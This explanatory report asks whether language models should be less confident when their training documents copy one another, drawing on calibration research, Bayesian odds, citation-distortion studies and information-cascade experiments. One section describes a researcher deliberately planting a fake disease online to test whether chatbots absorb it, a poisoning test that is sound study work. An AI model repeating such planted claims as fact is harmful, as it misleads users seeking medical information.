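# Should a language model be less confident where its training sources copy one another?

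## What the question asks, and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including answers to questions, after being trained on a very large collection of documents. Many of those documents repeat one another. A newspaper may reprint an agency story, a website may paraphrase the newspaper, and a student essay may paraphrase the website, which adds three documents to the collection but no new evidence. Journalists and intelligence analysts call this circular reporting when it makes one source look like several. This report is about how circular reporting in the training text should affect a model's confidence.

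Suppose someone asks a model what year the bridge in a small town opened. The model answers 1911 and says it is 95% likely to be right. Its training text contained a thousand documents that give 1911 as the year, and none that give another. All of them trace back to a 1950s newspaper column whose writer gave the date from memory without checking it. The date may well be right, but the thousand documents are about as much evidence as one columnist's memory, and 95% seems high for that.

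That complaint raises three questions: whether anyone can detect that the documents depend on one another, who is in a position to do so, and whether the model's stated confidence should fall if someone can.

It matters who is expected to detect the copying, because a model and its developer can inspect different things. A model answering from its weights alone (the numbers set during training) has no documents to inspect. A model with documents in front of it, because a search tool fetched them or a user pasted them in, can compare wording, dates and bylines. The developer has the whole training collection, the corpus, and can search it for duplicates or try to find the document behind a particular answer, a task that *DataDignity* (2026) calls "pinpoint provenance". So a developer might quickly establish that the information about the bridge comes from one source, while the model that answers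 questions about the bridge has no access to that finding.

The positions also overlap, because a model that reads ten articles about the bridge still carries whatever it absorbed in training. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a study of AI systems that multiply reports without multiplying evidence, Bara (2026) points out that a model told only to paraphrase a report may correct or supplement it from its own parameters. If the ten articles match what the model absorbed earlier, they may both come from the same newspaper column.

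### How a model learns from text

Developers first collect and clean text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained on about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from a pool of 9 trillion. Then, in pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and has to predict the next token. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. This stage takes weeks or months and produces a "base model", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. In post-training, developers refine the base model with further examples and with rewards for the outputs they want.

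A base model approximates the distribution of text in its corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that this text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. A good base model gives 1911 a high probability after the words "the bridge opened in" because 1911 follows those words in the documents. Nothing in training checks whether the writer of any document had looked the date up.

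The weights also contain no list of sources. Training on a document changes many weights very slightly, and each weight holds only the accumulated result of changes from many documents. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, reports that a model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default.

Asking the model for its references may not solve this problem. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models working from memory made up 86% to 91% of the references they gave, and in which 24% to 46% of the few genuine references were paired with the wrong claim. Those studies are from 2023 and 2024, and current models may invent fewer. To improve the model's citations, Huang and colleagues had to add an index that ordinary training leaves out, by attaching a title to every document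 and giving the model extra training in linking facts to titles.

### Three things that go by the name of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in an answer in several ways. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods and sorts them into three families. These methods can give different results for the same answer, so it matters which one an experiment used.

At each step, the model assigns a **token probability** to every possible next token, so a researcher with access to these probabilities can see how likely "1911" was. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean over the answer's tokens to adjust for length. This score depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding the answers fixed and changing only the preceding text. The average score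 was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

**Agreement across samples.** Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Such variation is a sign of low confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure confidence by grouping the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together, and taking the share of the largest group. If nine samples in ten give 1911, the model's confidence in 1911 is 90%.

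**Stated confidence** is the probability, or phrase like "almost certainly", that a model gives with its answer. It is the kind of confidence an ordinary user sees, and the kind the question about copying concerns.

The kinds of confidence that are easy to measure may not be good substitutes for stated confidence. Kim and Kang compared token probability with stated confidence in 20 pairings of model and question set. In 8 of them, changing the text before the answer was enough to reverse which measure had the smaller calibration error.

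None of the three definitions refers to where an answer came from, and all three measures could be high for the bridge. Agreement across samples is perhaps the easiest to misread, since ten matching samples from one set of weights look rather like ten separate witnesses.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. If only 60% are, the model is overconfident by 20 points at that level. Expected calibration error, a common summary measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins.

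Calibration always holds or fails over some set of questions, and this turns out to matter a lot for copying. Suppose a model gives 90% to each of 100 answers and gets 90 right. That is perfect calibration. Now suppose 20 of the 100 questions come from fields like the history of our bridge, where everything leads back to one or two unchecked statements, and the model gets 12 of those right and 78 of the other 80. On the copied fields its 90% should have been 60%. On the rest it should have been 97.5%. The overall score hides both errors, because they cancel. (The figures are made up, but any test that pools well-sourced and badly sourced questions can behave this way.)

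We have some reason to expect base models to be fairly well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by agreement across samples and found base models well calibrated on question-answering tasks when they replied in a word or a sentence. Post-training with reinforcement learning made calibration worse, and so did having the model reason step by step before answering. The researchers attribute the base models' good calibration to pre-training, which they think already makes the improvements that are easy to make. If a model were 70% confident on some class of questions and right on 60%, lowering its confidence would improve its predictions, so training tends to lower it.

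That argument depends on the text being right. Pre-training scores a prediction only against the next words of a document. If a thousand documents give 1911 as the year a bridge opened, lowering the probability of 1911 makes the predictions worse, whether or not the date is correct. The pressure toward calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues describe is therefore pressure to match the documents, and it helps the model match the truth only to the extent that the documents are accurate.

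### Sources, reports and roots

Everyday talk of "many sources" blurs several things that need separate names.

A *source* is the person, instrument or body that first observed or produced a piece of information. A *report* is one document or statement that contains a claim, whether or not its author checked it. An *evidence root* is the original observation or dataset from which one or more reports descend. A *copy* is a report that repeats an earlier one, verbatim or in paraphrase, without adding a new observation. The bridge example has one source (the columnist), one evidence root (what the columnist remembered) and a thousand reports, of which 999 are copies. A *circular corpus* is a body of text, like this one, whose documents mostly support one another and lead back to few roots.

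Real documents often mix copied and new material. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) represents such reports in a family tree. Exactly one report introduces each root, and every later report that carries the root must link to a parent that also carries it. A "pure relay" introduces no root. A mixed report passes on an old root and adds a new one, as a local website would if it repeated the columnist's date and printed a photograph of the dated plaque on the bridge. The website and the column together have two roots, however many other pages mention 1911.

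Two reports are *independent*, as the term is used here, when their errors are unrelated once the truth of the claim is fixed. The truth has to be fixed because accurate reports agree with each other. If the bridge opened in 1911, two careful historians working in different archives will both write 1911. Their reports are not independent if one historian getting the date wrong makes the other more likely to get it wrong too. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) explain that for votes to be independent, the fact itself (guilty or not guilty) has to be the latest cause that all the votes share. In a courtroom it hardly ever is, since the jurors have all seen the same evidence, and misleading evidence can lead them all to the same mistake.

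Bara gives a more everyday example, in which three analysts say a company is likely to default. One worked through the audited accounts, one saw the banks' payment records, and one talked to suppliers. Three other analysts make the same forecast, each with a different detailed argument, but all three arguments are based on a single credit-rating report. A reader who sees only the forecasts and the arguments may well find the second group as convincing as the first.

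A report that shares a root with another can still be useful. A second analyst who reads the same credit-rating report may catch a figure that the first one misread. Reports with separate roots may still be dependent, Bara adds, because two datasets can sample the same population and two sensors can suffer the same interference. Tracing reports to their roots reveals the connections that somebody recorded, but it cannot prove that there are no others.

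### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a report should change a belief, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 in its favor has 7 chances in 12 of winning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) states that the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

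Say the bridge opened in either 1911 or 1912, with even odds between them, and the columnist gets such dates right 70% of the time. The column then gives

1 × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 2.33, which is a probability of 2.33 / 3.33 = 0.70.

A second report of the same quality, independent of the column, multiplies the odds by another 2.33 and brings the probability to about 0.845. A copy of the column leaves the probability at 0.70. Someone who repeats the column will write 1911 whether or not 1911 is correct, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Counting the copy as a second independent report is *double counting*. Reaching the model's 95% would take about four independent reports of this quality, and there is only one for the bridge.

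### Thin support is not falsehood

Correcting for double counting returns the probability to 0.70, not to 0.50 or below. One report from a moderately reliable columnist is still a reason to think that the bridge opened in 1911, and a thousand copies do not weaken that reason.

A circular corpus can also justify high confidence. If the single root were an engineer's signed record of the opening, and such records were right 99 times in 100, the same arithmetic would give 0.99 from that root alone, well above the figure for two independent columnists. Confidence therefore depends on how reliable each root is as well as how many there are. Copies cannot raise the figure beyond what the root supports.

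Thin support also makes a belief easier for new evidence to change, which a single probability does not show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an urn from which someone has drawn 750 red balls and 250 black ones, making 0.75 a reasonable probability for red. Three reds in four draws give the same proportion. One more black ball lowers the proportion to 0.749 in the long series and to 0.60 in the short one. A belief that rests on one root is like the short series, and a reader deciding whether to look further would want to know that as well as the probability.

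Language models can badly confuse thin support for a claim with evidence that it is false. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models read news reports and accepted or rejected their claims. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims when it had a single report. When it had three copies and a note saying that they all came from one source, it rejected every claim, including true ones about people the experimenters had invented. It should have accepted about the same share as with one report.

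## How one source comes to look like many

Reprinting, paraphrase and citation could have produced the thousand documents about the bridge without anyone lying. Reprinting is the easiest to recognise because the words stay the same. Nguyen (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, borrows Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident with each headline. Few people would make that mistake with identical copies, but it is much easier to make when each writer rephrases the claim and adds a footnote.

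Scientific papers are a good place to watch this happen, because scientists write down whom they are repeating.

### A claim about muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta-amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or established.

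Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for every English-language article that might mention the relevant molecules together with muscle disease. The search found 766 papers, of which 242 discussed these molecules in this disease. From those 242 papers, Greenberg collected every statement about the claim and every reference cited for it, 675 citations in all, and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers. The result was a network, complete up to October 2007, with papers as points and citations as arrows between them.

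An algorithm like those search engines use to find authoritative web pages then picked out the ten most authoritative papers. All ten supported the claim, but only four contained experimental data on it, and all four came from one laboratory. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data, without citing each other. So the belief rested on perhaps three sets of data, and a flaw in one laboratory's methods could have affected them all. Greenberg did find such flaws. The papers did not report how many fibres were affected, and the chemicals used for detection could not reliably distinguish beta-amyloid from the larger protein it comes from.

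Six other papers, in print the whole time, reported data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three of them came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in the other seven. A typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six papers came from the same laboratory as the four authoritative papers.

Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*. The bias seems to have been against the findings rather than particular people, since it also affected the laboratory's own contrary papers. One of those papers received no further citations from the people who wrote it, although they cited other papers with data 104 times when writing about beta-amyloid.

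Greenberg calls it *amplification* when authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, which are chains of one or more citations. If ten new papers each cite a review that cites four laboratory papers, they add ten citations and fifty paths. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view ended the period with 21 citations and 28 paths. Four review papers by one research group carried 95% of all the paths, compared with 8% for four other papers picked at random.

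The papers with data therefore count six to four against the claim, while the citations count 636 to 21 in its favour. Neither count properly measures the evidence, but if a language model were trained on this literature, the balance in its training data would be much closer to the second.

Greenberg also tested how much the bias mattered by simulating a network in which every supportive statement acknowledged the contrary findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities too. This suggests that repetition misled readers here because it was selective. If authors had repeated both sides equally, the literature would have been just as repetitive, but readers would have seen a dispute.

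Some authors also changed what they passed on. Greenberg groups these distortions under the name *invention*:

- **Citation transmutation** turns a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. One team wrote that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited them for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage.
- **Citation diversion** changes the meaning of a finding. One group had found no beta-amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this work as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive paths.
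- **Dead end citation** points to a paper with nothing on the subject. Of 37 citations for the claim that amyloid comes early, nine led to papers that made no statement about timing.
- **Back door invention** passes off conference abstracts as full papers, which makes a claim look as if reviewers had seen the methods and data. Seven papers did this, with 17 citations to 12 abstracts.
- **Title invention** announces an experimental result in the title of a paper that contains no such experiment.

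The same problems appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 successful proposals that mentioned the claim and received nine, eight of which showed citation bias or invention. Grants won this way pay for more papers, and the researchers who write them have a reason to keep repeating the claim.

Greenberg did no experiments on whether the claim is true, and one claim cannot show how common the pattern is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, describes something similar: its authors mapped the references of 51 follow-up studies and found heavy mutual citation, while a paper that questioned whether the operation works had only two citations. Greenberg expects that many repeated biomedical claims do rest on sound data, and that their authors are sensibly trusting colleagues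 who know more. (Copying can be reasonable for each person who does it, even when the result is bad for everyone.)

Researchers can also leave out a contrary study without meaning to. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher on children's language problems recalls giving talks that cited three twin studies, all of which had found a strong genetic component. For a year or two, the researcher failed to mention a fourth study that had found something very different, despite knowing the result well and having collaborated with the study's authors. The researcher noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review.

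### How a finding loses its conditions

The myositis papers at least roughly matched what the original laboratory had claimed. Copies can also leave out the conditions under which a finding was true, and then even the original source does not support the copied claim.

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Becker's editorial in the *BMJ*, they reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, roughly a third of whom had received narcotics. The letter offered no evidence on people who take opioids at home for months to treat back pain.

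In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues at the University of Toronto looked up every article that had cited the letter, and two reviewers independently judged how each article described it. They found 608 citations. According to Inverse, 439 of these, or 72%, used the letter to support the safety of opioid prescriptions. The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter* reported that nearly 500 of the 608, about four in five, did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations rose sharply after the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995.

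Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. Their count does not establish that, because it covers only what authors wrote and not what doctors read or prescribed. It does show that many papers can badly misdescribe a text that takes under a minute to read.

Most of those authors probably hadn't read the letter. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes a likelier explanation. An author finds a claim in an intermediary paper and cites only the original that the paper cites, so the author appears to have checked the evidence. In a map of the citations, hundreds of people therefore appear to have consulted Porter and Jick directly, and the papers that spread the misreading can't be identified.

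This case is worse for a model's confidence than the bridge. Someone who traces "addiction is rare in patients who take opioids" to its root finds real data on tens of thousands of hospital patients, and might reasonably count that as one good source. But for patients outside hospital, the right count is closer to zero. Counting a claim's roots is therefore of limited use without checking that the root and the copies make the same claim.

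### Loops and false confirmation

Sometimes the original source later cites its own copies, so a reader who follows the references ends up back where they started.

Wikipedia is prone to this, because its editors ask for published sources and journalists consult Wikipedia. In 2008 a student named Dylan Breves added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker* in 2014. The line had no source, but nobody removed it. British newspapers started to use the nickname, and so did a book from a university press. Wikipedia's article then cited one of the newspapers as its source for the name. At that point the claim met the encyclopedia's formal standard better than it had at the start, although no one had added any evidence. (With a nickname, enough copying can eventually make the claim true. A bridge's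 opening date doesn't work that way.)

Secrecy can produce the same effect with no loop at all, as happened with the forged documents about uranium from Niger. The forgeries described a deal to sell Iraq several hundred tons of uranium a year. They reached governments in this order:

1. In October 2001 and February 2002, Italy's military intelligence service sent the CIA reports of the deal. The later report included text from the supposed agreement, but the CIA did not have the documents themselves.
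2. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave copies of the documents to the US embassy in Rome.
3. In November 2002 French officials told the United States that they, too, had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. To an American analyst this would have looked like a second country's confirmation.
4. In early 2003 the United States passed the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compared their format and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. In March the agency announced that they were not authentic.
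5. That same month, according to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence, Washington learned that the French assessment rested on the same documents.

Intelligence services hide their sources from one another for good reasons, but this makes it hard to tell whether an ally has found something independently or copied it. Whether Britain had independent evidence is disputed. President Bush attributed the claim about African uranium to the British government in January 2003, and an official British inquiry, the Butler review, concluded in 2004 that Britain had separate intelligence and that its statement was well founded. Showing that two reports share a source therefore doesn't show that a third does. Examining the documents exposed the forgeries, which further agreement among governments would not have done.

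### Missing voices and discredited voices

Nguyen argues that the term "echo chamber", often used for any closed circle of sources, covers two structures that need different remedies. In an *epistemic bubble*, relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Someone who gets the news from like-minded friends is in a bubble, and seeing the missing evidence may be enough to get them out. In an *echo chamber*, members have learned to distrust outsiders, so they can hear contrary evidence and still dismiss it.

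Both structures inflate confidence, but a bubble can do so without any copying. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and gathers advisers because they believe in it too. Each adviser may have reached that view independently, but their agreement is still much weaker evidence than it seems, because the believer chose them for it. The same would be true of a corpus if its collectors had picked documents partly for what they assert, and a search for copied text would not detect the problem.

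Nguyen writes about communities, but the distinction applies fairly directly to text. In a bubble, texts leave out opposing views. The myositis literature looks like a bubble because later authors left the six contrary papers unmentioned rather than attacking them. Adding such papers to a corpus, or giving them more weight, might well correct the omission.

An echo chamber produces plenty of text about the opposing view, but nearly all of it explains why the people who hold that view are corrupt or deceived. A developer who checked only whether the opposing view appears in the corpus would find it often and might conclude that coverage was balanced. Adding outside documents may not help much, because the corpus already contains reasons to disbelieve them. Nguyen notes that members of echo chambers often expect outsiders to contradict them and take the contradiction as proof that they were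 right.

Nguyen observes that conspiracy theorists often treat independent outsiders as a single source. They may hold, for example, that climate scientists who work separately are all repeating one script. This is the reverse of double counting, and it leads people to give real agreement too little weight. An attempt to correct for copying could therefore backfire if a model learned who copies whom from what documents allege about each other. The model could end up discounting independent sources and trusting ones that copy one another.

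### What AI-written text adds

Language models are a new source of copies. A model can learn an error from the web and repeat it in new wording, which people then publish where developers will collect training data for the next model. Reports of such cases often don't distinguish errors that a model learned in training from errors that a search tool fetched. The difference matters because a developer can stop the search tool from using a page, but removing an error from the model's weights is much harder.

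The clearest evidence that an error has entered training data concerns the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper in 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent research, suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" appears directly across from "electron microscopy". Software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

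Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, accept that account and add a second error. The phrase appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. If mistranslation explains the phrase, several of the scientists who used it may have arrived at it without copying anyone. Their papers would still be dependent, because they all confused the same two Farsi words.

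Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still made the error. GPT-3 had no search tool, so the phrase must have been in its weights. After comparing what is known of the models' training data, Snoswell and colleagues concluded that the phrase most likely got there through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

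The evidence that the phrase also passed from models back into papers is weaker. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers, and it became more frequent in the 2020s. Writing with AI could explain the increase, but so could plagiarism or more mistranslation. People also helped make the phrase seem legitimate. When Retraction Watch asked about one of the papers, the publisher Elsevier defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", even though the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

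Grokipedia shows how one source can look like two in retrieval. Elon Musk's company xAI launched this AI-written encyclopedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that it began by copying hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia's articles and adding material from elsewhere. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 57 of the 100 websites Grokipedia cites most are also among the 100 Wikipedia cites most. When a reader finds the same statement in both, it often comes from a single source.

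The copying also added errors. Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no mistakes in Wikipedia's article about him and 32 in Grokipedia's version, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". A second Grokipedia article merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. Readers can propose corrections, but DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Grokipedia stopped reviewing them. Adair says updates resumed only in late September.

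In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, cited Grokipedia in some answers on obscure matters, such as Iranian institutions and the biography of a British historian. According to Dataconomy, it did not cite the site on subjects where Grokipedia's errors were already widely known. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia for some queries. Few answers cite Grokipedia. By October 2026 the analytics firm Ahrefs had counted 356,200 AI citations of it and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, a ratio of about 1 to 70, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). But a chatbot has few other pages to compare on an obscure subject, so one bad article can do more harm there than the ratio suggests.

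All these figures count pages that chatbots cited while answering. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* points out that citing AI-written text is different from training on it. Developers may well have trained newer models on Grokipedia, since it is on the open web, but citation counts don't show whether they did.

The two routes are hard to separate in the case of "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly linked to screen use. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up. According to Smithsonian Magazine, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) about it in early 2024. The team left obvious clues, such as a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". She told Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that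 they also wrote in the text that the whole paper was made up, and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements.

Several chatbots nevertheless came to treat the disease as real. When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms, they first suggested ordinary conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania once she had ruled those out. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints in a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she doesn't describe comparing their answers before and after the citation.

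She planted the material with Common Crawl in mind, which suggests the models learned it in training. But she also says that current chatbots take in live information from the internet, and that she noticed "immediately" that they had picked up the blog posts. Pre-training is too slow for that, so a very quick response would point to search. Asking the models the same questions with search switched off would have distinguished between the two explanations.

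## Information cascades: why sensible people copy

A scientist who repeats a claim from ten respected papers without redoing their biopsies is usually acting sensibly. In 1992, economists showed how a series of sensible decisions like this can lead a whole group to the wrong conclusion.

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives the example of two neighboring restaurants, A and B. A hundred diners arrive one at a time. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better restaurant, and each has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the one diner with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner works out what the first tip must have been. It cancels the second diner's own tip for B, leaving only the 51% chance to go on, so the second diner chooses A too. The third diner learns nothing from this, because the second would have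 chosen A with either tip. The third and all later diners are therefore in the same position as the second. All hundred eat at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

None of the diners made a mistake, given what they knew. Banerjee calls the damage a "herd externality" because ignoring a tip harms the people further back in the line. If the second diner had followed the tip for B, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone else.

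### The bridge, one historian at a time

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently built a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an *informational cascade*, a person's best choice no longer depends on their own information. The simplest version of the model fits the bridge well.

Suppose local historians publish the opening year one after another. The year is equally likely to be 1911 or 1912. Each historian has one private clue, such as a relative's recollection, which points to the right year 70% of the time. The clues are independent. Each historian sees the years others have published but not their clues, and wants only to be right. A historian who finds the two years equally likely tosses a coin.

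1. The first historian has nothing but a clue and publishes the year it points to. Everyone can therefore tell what the clue was.
2. The second historian publishes the same year if the second clue agrees. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel and the coin decides.
3. Suppose the first two both published 1911. The first publication multiplies the odds of 1911 by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The second is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. The second historian would publish 1911 with probability 0.85 if that year is right (0.7 plus half of 0.3) and 0.65 if it is wrong (0.3 plus half of 0.7). That multiplies the odds by only 1.31, to 3.05. If the third historian's clue points to 1912, it divides the odds by 2.33 and leaves them at 1.31, which still favors 1911. So the third historian publishes 1911 whatever the clue.
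4. The fourth historian knows this, learns nothing from the third, and faces the same decision. So does everyone who follows.

If the first two historians disagree, their clues must have pointed in opposite directions. The odds are then even again, and the third historian is in the same position as the first. Each pair disagrees with probability 0.21, so the chance that ten historians, or five pairs, avoid a cascade is 0.21 to the fifth power, about 4 in 10,000.

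The long-run chance of a correct cascade follows from what one pair can do. Write *p* for the reliability of a clue. A pair starts a correct cascade with probability p² + p(1 − p)/2, which is 0.595 here, and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)/2, which is 0.195. Otherwise the process starts again. Dividing 0.595 by the 0.79 chance that a pair starts some cascade gives

P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)] ≈ 0.753,

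and about 0.247 for a wrong one. The formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues derived for a finite number of people approaches this value as the line grows. Three of them, with Omer Tamuz, state the limit itself in a later survey, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*.

A reader who finds a thousand historians in unanimous agreement on 1911 should be 75.3% confident, because the first two bring the odds to 3.05 to 1 and the other 998 don't change them. A single clue would have justified 70% confidence, and two independent clues 84.5%. If the reader could see all thousand clues, roughly 700 would point to the right year, leaving practically no doubt.

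| Reliability of one clue | A thousand unanimous historians | Two independent clues that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 75.3% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 94.0% | 98.8% |

This gets worse when the first person to speak is respected. If everyone knows that the first historian's clue is 71% reliable and the others' are 70%, the second historian defers to the first even when their clues conflict, instead of flipping a coin. The cascade then starts one person earlier, and the whole crowd's agreement reflects only the first clue. The survey mentions an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from least to most senior.

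### What people do in the laboratory

In the model, nobody leaves a cascade, but real people do. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 by having six people guess in turn which of two equally likely states was true. Each had a private signal that was right two times in three. At that reliability, the formula predicts that 71% of cascades will be correct.

In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues compare 45 rounds of that experiment with their own data. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of those rounds, and formed but broke in another 27%. Participants whose signal contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

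Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences with 20 or 40 students each. A die roll selected one of two urns, one with more blue balls and the other with more red. Each student privately saw one ball from the selected urn, and its color matched that urn's more common color five or six times in nine, depending on the sequence. The students then took turns guessing the urn, and everyone saw each guess on screen. A correct guess earned $1 and a wrong one 10 cents.

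Cascades formed in every sequence, but with 40 students, only 8 of 116 sequences had one that lasted to the end. Most cascades collapsed, and new ones formed. The students who broke them had seen a contrary ball 84% of the time, so the breaks carried information. Wrong cascades that broke were followed by a correct one in more than 21% of cases, while correct cascades that broke were followed by a wrong one in fewer than 6%.

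Lasting cascades were much more common when the signals were more reliable. Among sequences of 20 students, 12 of 90 had a lasting cascade when signals were right two times in three, compared with 28 of 30 in a single extra session where signals were right three times in four. The 70% reliability in the bridge example falls between the two, so these results don't settle how stable its cascade would be.

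Cascades break partly because people favor their own information. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average participant abandoned a private signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

The bias is probably smaller than Weizsäcker found. He estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the participants what it was. *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) used the true values with a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions. It found that people gave up their own signal once it was 61% likely to be wrong, rather than 68%. When following others was best, participants earned 87% of what they could have. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also report a single experiment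 with almost 20,000 observations in which the bias nearly disappeared.

A second historian with even a slight preference for their own clue follows it in a tie instead of tossing a coin. Two matching years for the bridge then imply two matching clues, which justify 84.5% confidence. A third historian with a contrary clue still faces odds of 2.33 to 1 against it, above both estimates of the threshold, and joins the cascade. So the cascade starts at the same point but rests on better evidence. In the data of Goeree and colleagues, 85% of participants facing a tie followed their own signal. With that share, their version of the formula gives 81% for the bridge.

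Later followers also add information if they might have dissented but didn't. In Goeree and colleagues' theory, people sometimes make errors, and errors with worse consequences are rarer. Every choice then gives some information, and beliefs eventually converge on the truth. A thousand real people would therefore probably tell an observer more than the thousand historians in the model would, provided that each person has their own signal.

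### What breaks a cascade

Without such errors, a cascade is no firmer after a thousand followers than after three. Suppose someone finds a new clue about the bridge that points to 1912 and shows it to everybody. The odds for 1911 are 3.05, and the next historian's private clue can shift them by a factor of 2.33. If the public clue divides the odds by more than 1.31, a historian whose private clue also points to 1912 will publish 1912. A public clue that is only 57% reliable is enough to do this, even after a thousand publications. The historians' own clues then affect what they publish again, though the public clue alone doesn't reverse the consensus.

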